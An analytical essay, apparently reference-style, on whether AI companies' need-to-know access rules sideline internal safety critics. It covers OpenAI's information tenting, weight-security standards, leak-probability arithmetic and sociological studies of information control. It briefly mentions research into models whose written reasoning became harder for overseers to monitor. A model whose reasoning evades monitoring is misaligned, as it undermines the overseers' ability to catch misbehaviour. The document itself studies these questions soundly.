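# Whether need-to-know restrictions are used to sideline internal critics at AI companies

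## How need-to-know rules work inside an AI company

Under a need-to-know rule, a person gets a piece of secret information only if their assigned work requires it, however much the organization trusts them. Armed forces and intelligence services have long used such rules, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now apply them to parts of their research. These companies also use compartmentalization, which means dividing information into parts that are each open only to the people named on an access list.

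Critics say need-to-know lists are also used to exclude inconvenient people. Safety staff or board members who never see a test result or a launch plan cannot object to it, and leadership can cite security as the reason for leaving them out. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, raised a related worry in a published letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside safety auditors "much more limited access and scope".

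The companies reply that spies and thieves want their secrets and could easily get them through insiders. An OpenAI spokesperson described the company as one of the most targeted organizations in the world, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Three weeks earlier, the US Justice Department had announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.

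Suppose a safety researcher learns after a launch that a project changed how its model reasons, and that she was never on the project's access list. The project's owner may have limited the list to the people building the model because each additional name raised the risk of a leak. This is a security need, and it would also have excluded a supporter of the project in her position. Or the owner may have expected her to object and used security as a pretext for leaving her out. The owner may also have copied the names from the engineering team's roster without thinking of her, which would make it an unintended exclusion. She lost her influence on the decision in all three cases, but only in the case of pretext did anyone set out to sideline her, which means removing her influence by keeping her from the information, the meeting or the job she would need. Motives can also be mixed. An owner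 may sincerely fear leaks and also be glad that a persistent objector lacks clearance.

### From classification to punishment

A restriction starts when someone decides that something is sensitive. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI's description of the computers on which it trains its models, lists unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) first among the things to protect, followed by algorithmic secrets and the open-ended category of "other sensitive assets". Whoever applies the label has wide discretion, because colleagues who cannot see the material cannot easily dispute it. A written classification scheme narrows that discretion, but some companies may not have one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, introduces formal data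 classification only at the third of its five security levels.

The owner of the material then decides who gets access. OpenAI built a service called AccessManager for this. Each resource has a policy, which can be strict or loose, naming the people who can approve access. Whoever writes the policy chooses these approvers and so holds much of the power in the system. OpenAI did not explain in the 2024 post who writes the policies or whether safety staff have a say in them.

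An employee who wants access searches for the resource and requests a role that opens it. In OpenAI's 2024 version of this process, the company's GPT-4 model suggested a suitable role. OpenAI wanted roles to be narrow because a broad one exposes more if an attacker takes over the account. Narrow roles suit an engineer who works on one component better than a safety reviewer, who has to notice trouble wherever it arises and often can't specify in advance which file will matter. The reviewer also has to know that a project exists before she can ask to join it.

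Approvers decide on the request. OpenAI requires more than one of them to agree before granting access to storage that holds model weights, so that a single bribed or deceived manager cannot let an accomplice in. This also makes access easier to refuse than to grant, because any one approver can block it. Access to sensitive resources also expires after a set period. That limits the damage from stolen accounts and from people who have changed jobs, but a reviewer can also lose access to a project simply because nobody renewed it, even if no one decided to remove her.

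OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules for advanced AI, lists detailed logs among the protections for unreleased weights. Security staff can use such logs to trace a theft. If the logs also record refused requests, they could help show whether an owner turned safety staff away more often than engineers. But the company holds the logs, and they would not include employees who never requested access because they hadn't heard of the project.

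The employer that punishes a breach also decides what counts as one and how serious it is. OpenAI accused the three safety employees it dismissed of mishandling sensitive information, an accusation they dispute, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

### Information tenting at OpenAI

The Financial Times gave the fullest public account of such a system in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI. Staff there called it "information tenting". Only employees whom the company had "read in" to a project, meaning briefed and cleared for it, had access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes restrictions on code, data and even conversations between teams. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system also separated senior staff from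 one another, depending on the project.

Most accounts use the example of o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers, which OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only employees with clearance for Strawberry could discuss it in shared office space. The Decoder reports that people on the project could talk about it only with colleagues who also had access. Under either version, employees without access could not learn about the project by overhearing colleagues, which is how many people in an ordinary office first hear of something they might question.

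OpenAI used physical and technical barriers to back up the rule on talking. It put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms and kept its most sensitive technology on computers with no internet connection. Its other internal systems could reach outside networks only with explicit approval.

OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, only partly explains these measures. OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation uses the answers a product gives its users, so shutting colleagues out of a project does not stop it. Two of the measures also predate DeepSeek's model, since the Strawberry tent was up in 2024 and OpenAI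 had described the block on outgoing internet traffic by June of that year.

So DeepSeek cannot be the reason tenting began, though it may well be the reason it spread. A general fear of espionage is a better explanation. US authorities warned technology start-ups in 2024 that foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the changes are part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any particular incident. The fact that DeepSeek doesn't fully explain tenting is therefore weak evidence that security was a pretext.

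Staff complained that the restrictions slowed work and blocked collaboration, but nobody in these complaints alleged that they were imposed to shut out safety staff. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times about the early period. According to SiliconANGLE, the same person added that the company had since begun to give more people access to what they needed without opening other projects to them. This change looks like a correction of access lists that had been drawn too crudely, which suggests that the exclusion was unintended. The evidence would be more informative if we knew who got access late and whether they included safety reviewers.

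All-or-nothing access is especially hard on reviewers. An engineer who joins a project needs most of the project's restricted material, but a reviewer may need only the test results and a description of what changed. If the project's owner cannot share those without giving access to everything, the cautious choice is to refuse access.

OpenAI guarded some projects closely but left much else open, according to reporting from 2026. Five people cited by AsiaOne said the company stored most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the security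 start-up Hacktron used a bug in OpenAI's community forum to reach the shared repository in less than 72 hours, and stopped there. OpenAI has been strengthening its security, and in August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources.

Restrictions may be uneven because a company with limited security staff would sensibly protect its most valuable projects first. But when only a few projects are closed, someone has to judge which ones, and the projects most worth stealing are often also the ones a safety reviewer would most want to examine.

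### Weights, methods and decisions

The strength of the security argument depends on what the company is restricting. It is strong for model weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Weights are also easy to restrict, because they are files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, and hardly anyone needs to take a copy away. Safety testers have to run the model, and sometimes retrain it or examine its inner workings, but they can do that under supervision on the company's own machines. As long as they have that access, a strict list of who may copy the weights barely hinders their work.

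Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building or training models, are harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these methods are often compact and easy to pass on. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a casual conversation or a screen a visitor sees. Securing a server room isn't enough to prevent these leaks, so the RAND team make compartmentalization the central principle of protection. It gets stricter from the second of their five levels to the fifth, to reduce both the number of devices that hold a given method and the number of people who know it completely.

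The second aim directly conflicts with criticism. A reviewer needs something close to the complete picture to judge whether a new training method makes a model dangerous, and the scheme works by limiting how many people have that picture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would take, but they do not urge every company to reach the top one. They warn that the highest levels would probably reshape how an organization works, including by limiting researchers' travel and communication. A company may also choose different levels for different assets. In their example, a company guards its weights at level four and its methods at level two.

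Decision information is everything that explains what the company is doing and why: test results, incident reports, launch plans and the reasons for choices. Security is a weaker reason to withhold it, since a thief who learns that a model failed a safety test still cannot build the model. But an incident report may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may record dangerous answers. Plans can also interest a foreign government. The engineer arrested in October 2026 had used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a court filing that AsiaOne cites. These are reasons to remove particular passages or limit who sees particular documents, but they hardly justify keeping a reviewer from learning that a test failed.

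Some documents contain both safety findings and algorithmic secrets. One of the fired employees, Tomek Korbak, had studied why the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. Overseers read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. If the cause lies in how the company built or trained the models, explaining the safety problem also means revealing an algorithmic secret. The document's owner and a safety reviewer could then disagree in good faith about whether the reviewer should see it, because the same text describes a method the company wants to protect and a risk the reviewer needs to know about.

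### Who the critics are, and what they need to see

An internal critic is an employee or director whose role or conviction leads them to question leadership's decisions. Some safety researchers are paid to do this. They test models and look for the causes of bad behaviour, so they need to run the models before release, see how training changed, and read the records when something goes wrong. They also need colleagues who will talk to them, and the value of those conversations is clearest where they are restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes one such case, OpenAI's November 2026 pilot for outside safety assessors. Apollo Research, one of the four organizations taking part, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. None of the four can read the company's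 internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. An employee excluded from a restricted project has much the same difficulty as these assessors, because she does not know whom to ask or what to ask about.

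Reviewers who advise on a launch need less technical detail, but they need it complete and on time. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does this work, and its recommendations inform the company's written case that a model's remaining risks are acceptable. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires that case to include the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The group would struggle to identify those conditions from a summary of the tests that left out the failed runs and the testers' doubts.

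Directors are furthest from the work and depend most on others for what they know. They need decision information (which tests a model failed, what incidents occurred, and who inside the company disagreed and why) but rarely need model weights or methods. Most decision information reaches them through a gatekeeper, a person who controls what gets passed on to decision-makers. The gatekeeper is usually an executive whose own choices are under review.

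Other critics have no reviewing role. OpenAI counts employee reports among the ways it detects safety incidents, but an engineer can report only what she can see. Internal critics also don't always want more openness. According to AsiaOne, the staff who warned OpenAI's leaders and board about security for years wanted tighter controls, and some became convinced that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. To make their case, they needed to know who had access to what, information that a security department has good reason to restrict.

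## What restricting access protects, and what admitting critics costs

The employees who wanted tighter controls at OpenAI could point to real thefts. One of the best documented took place at Google, where Linwei Ding had been a software engineer since 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips, networking cards and software that join thousands of processors into a supercomputer for training AI models. During those months, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

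A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, which Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison and ordered him to pay more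 than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

Ding's short sentence does little to weaken the security argument. Google lost control of its secrets whether he meant to help China's government or himself, and if a disorganized employee could keep copying files for about a year, a trained spy could presumably do more. But a need-to-know rule would have stopped only part of this theft. A Justice Department official said Ding "abused his privileged access", and such a rule still gives engineers the files their work requires. Narrower access might have reduced what he could take, since one engineer probably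 didn't need documents on everything from chip design to networking cards. An alarm on large uploads to personal accounts would have addressed the theft more directly.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The breach supports restricting access even among people the company trusts completely, because an outsider who takes over one employee's account can read whatever that employee can read. Each person added to a forum gives an attacker another account that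 could be used to read it.

Weights have leaked as well. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Each researcher had received a copy, so Meta could not stop any of them from passing it on. Meta would have kept more control if the researchers had run the model on its own machines.

More recent incidents are similar. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he took confidential files shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In 2026, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder was arrested, and the start-up Hacktron showed that an outsider could reach OpenAI's shared code. The people in these cases were engineers and outside hackers, and none is known to have been a safety reviewer. That is some evidence about who poses a risk of theft,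 but court cases are a skewed sample because prosecutors pursue people who steal for gain, while a company that suspects a critic of leaking will usually just dismiss her.

Leaks to the press more often concern decision information. Insiders told reporters that the 2023 intrusion had happened, and in 2026 insiders described years of ignored warnings about security. Such stories embarrass a company without giving anyone the means to build its models. But a news report can still help a rival. Reuters described OpenAI's Strawberry project in July 2024, two months before the company released o1, and competitors could infer from the report that OpenAI was betting on step-by-step reasoning.

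### What security standards ask for

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, was the first detailed public plan for protecting weights against attackers of different strengths. It lists 38 ways to steal weights. Its recommendations include keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, authorizing fewer people to access the weights, and setting up a programme to detect disloyal or compromised insiders. It also recommends hardening the interfaces through which people use a model, so that users cannot extract the weights.

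Companies and regulators adopted much of this advice. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required two people to authorize access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework tied its protections to RAND's security levels. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for companies to limit access to unreleased weights to the people and software that need it. It also calls for them to give model evaluation teams adequate access to the model and to information about it, with security measures suited to the risk.

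These standards limit access according to a person's work, so a company can comply with them and still give safety reviewers access if it counts safety review as work that requires it. Algorithmic secrets are a harder case because a reviewer has to learn them to judge them. How many reviewers a company should let learn such a secret depends on how much risk each additional person adds.

### The cost of one more person

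Suppose that n people know a secret, and that each leaks it in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one person keeps the secret is 1 − p, and the chance that all n do is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p, the chance that any one person with access leaks in a given year, is 0.1%. With 100 people on the access list, the yearly chance of a leak is 9.5%, and adding ten reviewers raises it to 10.4%. With five people on the list, the chance is 0.5%, and adding ten reviewers raises it to 1.5%. The added risk is about one percentage point in both cases.

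The expected loss from adding reviewers grows with the number of percentage points they add to the risk of a leak, whatever the risk was before. An executive may correctly object that ten reviewers would triple the risk to a five-person project, but the tripling is a poor guide to the decision. In this model, the reviewers add slightly more risk to the short list than to the long one, only because someone else on the long list is more likely to have leaked the secret anyway.

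If a leak would cause a loss L, and each reviewer has a yearly chance p of causing one, admitting k reviewers adds an expected loss of roughly k × p × L a year. Admitting them is worthwhile if they can be expected to prevent more harm than that. For example, if a leak would cost $1 billion and p is 0.1%, ten reviewers add an expected loss of $10 million a year. If they also have a 2% chance each year of preventing a $500 million mistake, they save an expected $10 million, and the company breaks even.

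Each additional reviewer adds less benefit, because the tenth will rarely notice a danger that the other nine missed. The cost, however, grows almost in proportion to k, so a few reviewers are better than none or many. In the same example, a single reviewer costs $1 million a year in expected leaks, so a company that admits nobody has to believe that even its best reviewer would prevent less than $1 million of harm.

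These numbers are illustrative, and p especially is a guess. At a company of 5,000 people, a p of 0.1% implies about five leakers a year. That might be too low for conversations with journalists, and it is surely too high for the theft of model weights. The loss from a leak varies even more than its probability. If leaking a failed test result would cost the company $10 million, letting ten people read only that result adds an expected loss of $100,000 a year, a hundredth of the cost in the earlier example. A company should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of information. It might let ten reviewers read the test results and two of them learn the training method, but let none of them copy the weights.

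This also explains why the most closely guarded projects are the hardest to open to reviewers. Companies keep their shortest access lists for their most valuable secrets, so L is large for those projects, which raises the cost of each added name. A short list by itself makes little difference to that cost.

A company bears most of the loss when a competitor gets its methods, but the harm that a safety reviewer prevents may fall mainly on the public. A company that counts only its own losses will admit fewer reviewers than the public would want. But the public can also suffer from a leak, for example if criminals obtain a model that helps them attack hospitals, so counting everyone's losses raises both the expected harm from leaks and the expected benefit of admitting reviewers.

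### Spies, careless colleagues and traceable leaks

People on the list differ in how risky they are, which the model ignores. Someone who reuses passwords or works on an unprotected laptop may be a greater risk than ten careful colleagues. So before a company turns away a reviewer to reduce risk, it should look at who is already on the list and how they work. Screening and supervised access can also lower p for reviewers.

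Another assumption is that p stays the same as the list grows. On a five-person project, a leaker knows that suspicion will quickly fall on her. With fifteen people, everyone has more cover, including the original five. If the longer list raised each person's probability of leaking from 0.1% to 0.2%, the yearly chance of a leak would be 3.0% instead of 1.5%. This effect, which the simple formula omits, is a good argument for short lists. Detailed logs and individually marked copies of documents weaken the argument, because they let investigators trace a leak even when many people had access.

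The model is furthest from reality when the threat is a determined spy. An intelligence service does not wait for someone to leak by chance. It studies the people on the list and approaches or hacks the ones who look weakest, and it needs to succeed only once. Suppose it tries everyone, and that each attempt succeeds with a probability of 5%. The same formula now gives very different results for long and short lists:

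| Chance that each person gives up the secret | List grows from 100 to 110 people | List grows from 5 to 15 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (ordinary leaks in one year) | 9.5% → 10.4% | 0.5% → 1.5% |
| 5% (a spy who tries everyone) | 99.4% → 99.6% | 22.6% → 53.7% |

Against such a spy, adding ten reviewers makes almost no difference to a list of 100, which is already practically certain to leak. On the five-person project, they raise the chance of a leak by 31 percentage points. The executive who resisted adding ten people to a small project was therefore right to worry, if this is the threat she faces. The shortcut of multiplying k by p is accurate only while the total chance of a leak is small, so here it would wrongly put the added risk at 50 percentage points in both cases.

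The 31 points apply only in a year when a spy makes such an attempt. The reviewers add about 0.6 percentage points to the average yearly risk if that happens one year in fifty, which is close to the figure for ordinary leaks, and all 31 if it happens every year. The added risk therefore depends heavily on how often capable governments make a serious attempt to steal a particular secret, and companies rarely publish evidence that would settle this. OpenAI has said that it is heavily targeted, but not how many of the attacks came from a government willing to pursue every person on a list.

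Even under this threat, the argument is much weaker against admitting one person to a small project than against admitting many. Adding one reviewer to the five-person list raises the spy's chance of success from 22.6% to 26.5%. A company could often offset that increase by removing someone who no longer works on the project.

### Whether critics are more likely to leak

Some managers would raise the serious objection that critics are more likely than other employees to leak secrets. Most employees gain nothing by leaking a secret to a journalist, but a safety researcher who believes that a launch endangers the public may see disclosure as a duty and accept losing her job for it. It would be odd for a company to take her convictions seriously but ignore the chance that they would lead her to leak.

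If each of the ten reviewers had a 1% yearly chance of leaking, ten times the engineers' rate, admitting them would raise the five-person project's yearly risk of a leak from 0.5% to 10%. To justify their access, they would have to prevent about ten times as much harm as if they leaked at the engineers' rate. OpenAI's disputed dismissals of three safety researchers are too few to show whether critics leak more often than other employees.

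A critic wants to warn people, so she has a motive to reveal that a model failed a test or that leadership overruled its reviewers. Publishing the training method would not help her case, and giving it to a foreign government would probably defeat her purpose. The information she is more likely to leak is therefore mostly information whose release does the least damage to security. But a document that proves her point may also describe a secret method, and a critic who copies files in a hurry may take more than she needs.

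Executives may still dread that kind of leak, because they can lose customers, investors or their jobs over it. These are real losses to the company, and an executive can count them in L. But a restriction meant to avoid embarrassment is not a security measure. If she counts embarrassment in L and then cites espionage as the reason for the restriction, she is giving a pretext, even if her arithmetic is right.

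Critics also reply that being ignored gives people a reason to leak. An employee who can take a concern to someone with the power to act on it has less need to go to a journalist. At OpenAI, insiders described security problems to reporters after years of internal warnings. This sequence is consistent with the critics' explanation but doesn't prove it, because the insiders may have had other reasons for talking.

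Excluding critics affects their ability to leak as well as their willingness. They cannot reveal a project they never learn about, but if they learn about it and lose the argument, they have more to reveal and may be angrier. For a project that reviewers would find alarming, excluding them may well lower the risk of disclosure in the short run. However, the company loses their judgement, and they may trust it less on every other project.

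### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Some secrets have a clear security reason. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some widely used forms of cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private on the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers, does not have these weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their own systems to it by mid-2027.

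In this case the method itself is dangerous, because anyone who learned it could start working on attacks while banks, hospitals and governments were still replacing the older encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also reports that some US intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it.

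Anthropic's earlier decisions also suggest that it restricts access to findings according to how dangerous they are. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time. On November 30 the company published further results, on a family of post-quantum methods. The cryptographer Goldwasser writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that an attack based on these results would need astronomical resources to threaten today's systems. Anthropic published the findings that posed little practical danger and withheld the ones that could help attackers. A company that mainly wanted to avoid scrutiny would have little reason to choose on that basis.

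The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects its communications, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the New York Times report of this request. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* in The Jerusalem Post. VandeHei was unsure whether every company complied. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention a pause in their joint statement.

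The same two people said the NSA was considering rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field, and called encryption something of a special case.

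Goldwasser agrees with responsible disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to assess and repair the problem, but she opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and a pause in legitimate work does not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. Goldwasser discloses in the article that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Her argument, which the companies cite in their own statement, does not depend on that interest.

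The circumstances of the discovery support her. If two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, others can probably find them too. Restricting access would then allow time for repairs, but it could not keep the secret for good. A leak would give attackers extra time, but the damage they could do in that time shrinks as more organizations move to the new standards. Continuing the restriction long after the migration would therefore need a different justification.

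While the affected standards remain in use, the calculation supports telling very few people the methods. If a leak could cause $100 billion in damage, each person who knows them adds $100 million a year in expected damage, even if p is only 0.1%. Few reviewers could justify that risk by checking the mathematics. But a safety reviewer may mainly need to know that an unreleased model can find such weaknesses, how reliably it does so, and what prevents a user from asking it to. The joint statement shows that such information can be separated from the methods. In it, the companies told the public that the weaknesses exist, which standards are unaffected and what they are doing about the problem, but withheld the methods. They could have told their own safety staff and directors at least as much months earlier. It is not publicly known whether they did.

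The leaks that followed also fit this distinction. The secret held for months, according to VandeHei, and then within about a week several news outlets reported the pauses and the NSA's role in them. Their sources, who may have worked in government or at the companies, revealed decisions, but the stories did not explain how to exploit the weaknesses.

A clearance requirement would make the separation more important. The US government normally grants clearances only to citizens, and many AI researchers come from other countries. A foreign safety reviewer could lose access to cryptography projects regardless of her opinion of them, and her employer could not restore it. Her exclusion would be unintended but required by law, and her employer could make up for it only by giving her the test results and the reasons for its decisions without the methods.

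## How control of information gives power over decisions

A reviewer who is shut out of a project loses her influence on it, whether a clearance rule excludes her or an executive does so on purpose. For more than a century, sociologists have studied how this happens, mostly in government offices and industrial firms. Many start from the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of power, the probability that a person in a relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. Control of information raises that probability because people do not resist a decision they haven't heard about.

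In *Organizational Power in Management and Organization Science*, a review of the research, Fleming and Spicer (2014) use the term "manipulation" for limiting which issues come up for discussion, or shaping them to fit what others already accept. They contrast it with coercion, in which one person tells another what to do "or else". The word "manipulation" suggests a deliberate plan, but much of what follows can also happen without one.

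### The official secret

Weber (1922) argued in *Economy and Society* that a ruler who depends on trained officials, whether a king, an elected president or a parliament, is always in the position of "a dilettante facing the expert". Officials increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret, which also protects them from criticism. They prefer a badly informed parliament because it is powerless, and they fight its attempts to gain expert knowledge independently.

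Weber accepted that companies have to hide some things from competitors, and that armies and diplomats have to hide some things from hostile states. Outside these areas, he thought, officials defend secrecy fanatically although they "cannot" justify it "with purely functional arguments". He also observed that any conflict with outsiders tends to strengthen the people already in charge. An AI company's leaders can therefore restrict access because of real spies and still gain power over their critics, so the fact that they benefit from a restriction is weak evidence of why they imposed it.

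Secrecy can also weaken rulers. When Frederick the Great of Prussia decreed the abolition of serfdom, his officials ignored the decrees as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber thought a constitutional king could control his officials better than an absolute one, because he could learn from public criticism what his officials did not tell him. Some rulers also convened councils of experts and used each expert to check the others. Weber expected such councils to disappear once rulers cared more about unified leadership than about thorough preparation.

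In a company, this means a chief executive who lets project owners shut out safety reviewers gives up one of his own checks on those owners. Some exclusion may therefore come from middle managers and work against the executives above them. Weber drew on a wide knowledge of history but took no measurements, so his account is best read as describing a tendency whose strength in any one organization is unknown.

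His contemporary Georg Simmel was more interested in how a secret changes the people who know it and the people who don't. Simmel (1906), in *The Sociology of Secrecy*, treated secrecy as morally neutral in itself. People hide their wrongdoing, but some also hide their best deeds to avoid seeming to want praise. Whatever the secret is, insiders value it more because others don't know it. Children boast "I know something that you don't know", and Simmel noted that this works even when there is no secret.

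Simmel called the belief that everything secret must be important a logically false but typical error. An engineer on a closed project may overrate what she has learned there and underrate a colleague who hasn't seen it. Simmel also thought that imagination and timidity magnify whatever is hidden. A safety researcher excluded from the project may therefore fear something worse than it contains, and become a more determined critic even if the restriction was meant to keep her quiet.

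Organizations also misjudge what they need to hide. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, governments concealed their debts, their taxes and the size of their armies, and foreign ambassadors spent much of their time getting information from servants. By the nineteenth century, governments were publishing such figures, which their predecessors would have thought impossible. An executive may likewise guard information about decisions out of a habit that nobody has re-examined.

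### One manager and a computer

Andrew Pettigrew, a British sociologist, studied how a single manager can use his place in the flow of information to control a decision. *Information Control as a Power Resource* (Pettigrew, 1972) describes how a large firm chose a new computer when few directors understood such machines. *The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process* (Pettigrew, 1975) describes four such decisions the firm made between 1957 and 1968. Several manufacturers competed for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million.

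The gatekeeper, whom Pettigrew called Jim Kenny, ran the computing department. The managers under him, who led the systems analysts and the programmers, favoured different manufacturers than he did but had little direct contact with the board. Kenny passed their technical assessments up to the directors and relayed the directors' wishes back to them. He also dealt with the manufacturers, so information from all three groups passed through him.

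Pettigrew spent long periods inside the firm, interviewed the people involved and collected their papers. He measured the filtering by counting how often the documents that Kenny sent to the board mentioned each manufacturer favourably or unfavourably. Kenny's own specialists disagreed about the merits of the manufacturer he preferred, but it fared best in these documents, and the board bought from it.

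Kenny could have got this result even if every statement in his papers was true, because what he repeated and what he left out would still have biased the directors' view. They could not easily notice the bias without the specialists' own assessments to compare with his papers.

The count establishes a slant but not bad faith, because Kenny would have written much the same papers if he sincerely thought that one computer was better. The directors also thought well of him, which Pettigrew treated as a separate source of power. A manager whom the board distrusted might have sent the same documents and lost. The study also covers only one firm, in which the gatekeeper won. Cases in which directors saw through a gatekeeper, or telephoned his staff themselves, would be less likely to attract a study of information control.

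The suppliers had unequal access to the people with power in the firm, and Pettigrew found that some also understood the firm better than others. A manufacturer with a good machine could be at a disadvantage because its salespeople did not know whose opinion counted. Outside safety assessors at OpenAI have a similar disadvantage because their contact with its staff is restricted.

### The price of getting one's way

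Kenny got the computer he wanted, but it may not have been a good one for the firm. Wolfgang Scholl, a German psychologist, studied how imposing one's will affects the knowledge available for a decision. In *Restrictive Control and Information Pathologies in Organizations* (1999), he defined restrictive control as imposing one's wishes against another person's interests, and promotive control as influencing others in keeping with their interests. Information pathologies are avoidable failures in how a group produces, shares and uses knowledge, such as when an engineer keeps a doubt to herself or a manager ignores a doubt she has raised.

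Scholl expected restrictive control to cause such failures because people who expect to lose the argument stop offering what they know, and someone who can impose a decision has little need to listen. The group then acts on less knowledge than its members have between them, which Scholl expected to make joint action less effective.

He tested this on successful and failed attempts at innovation in companies. He analysed interviews with participants and separately ran a statistical analysis of questionnaires. Both methods supported the theory. Information pathologies were more common where people had forced their wishes through, and they were associated with failure.

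However, the participants already knew how their projects had ended, and they may have blamed failures on an overbearing boss or a withheld report because that was an easy explanation. Managers may also have started forcing decisions through because a project was already going badly. Using two methods does not remove either problem, since the same people supplied both kinds of data. The results do fit Pettigrew's case and ordinary experience, and launching a new AI model is more like an innovation than routine business.

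If Scholl is right, an executive who excludes a critic usually learns less as a result. This makes it somewhat less likely that access restrictions are commonly a pretext for excluding critics, because an executive who wants a launch to go well has a reason to hear objections. An executive who has already decided may care more about getting agreement, and he may not notice what he missed until after the launch. Scholl's finding also does not apply to every access rule. A safety researcher who agrees that few people should know a training method is not being overruled when she is left off the list of people who know it, and she has no reason to withhold what she knows about other matters.

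### Danger that nobody conceals

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that hours earlier, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F. They warned that cold weather endangered the O-rings, rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping between the booster segments. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

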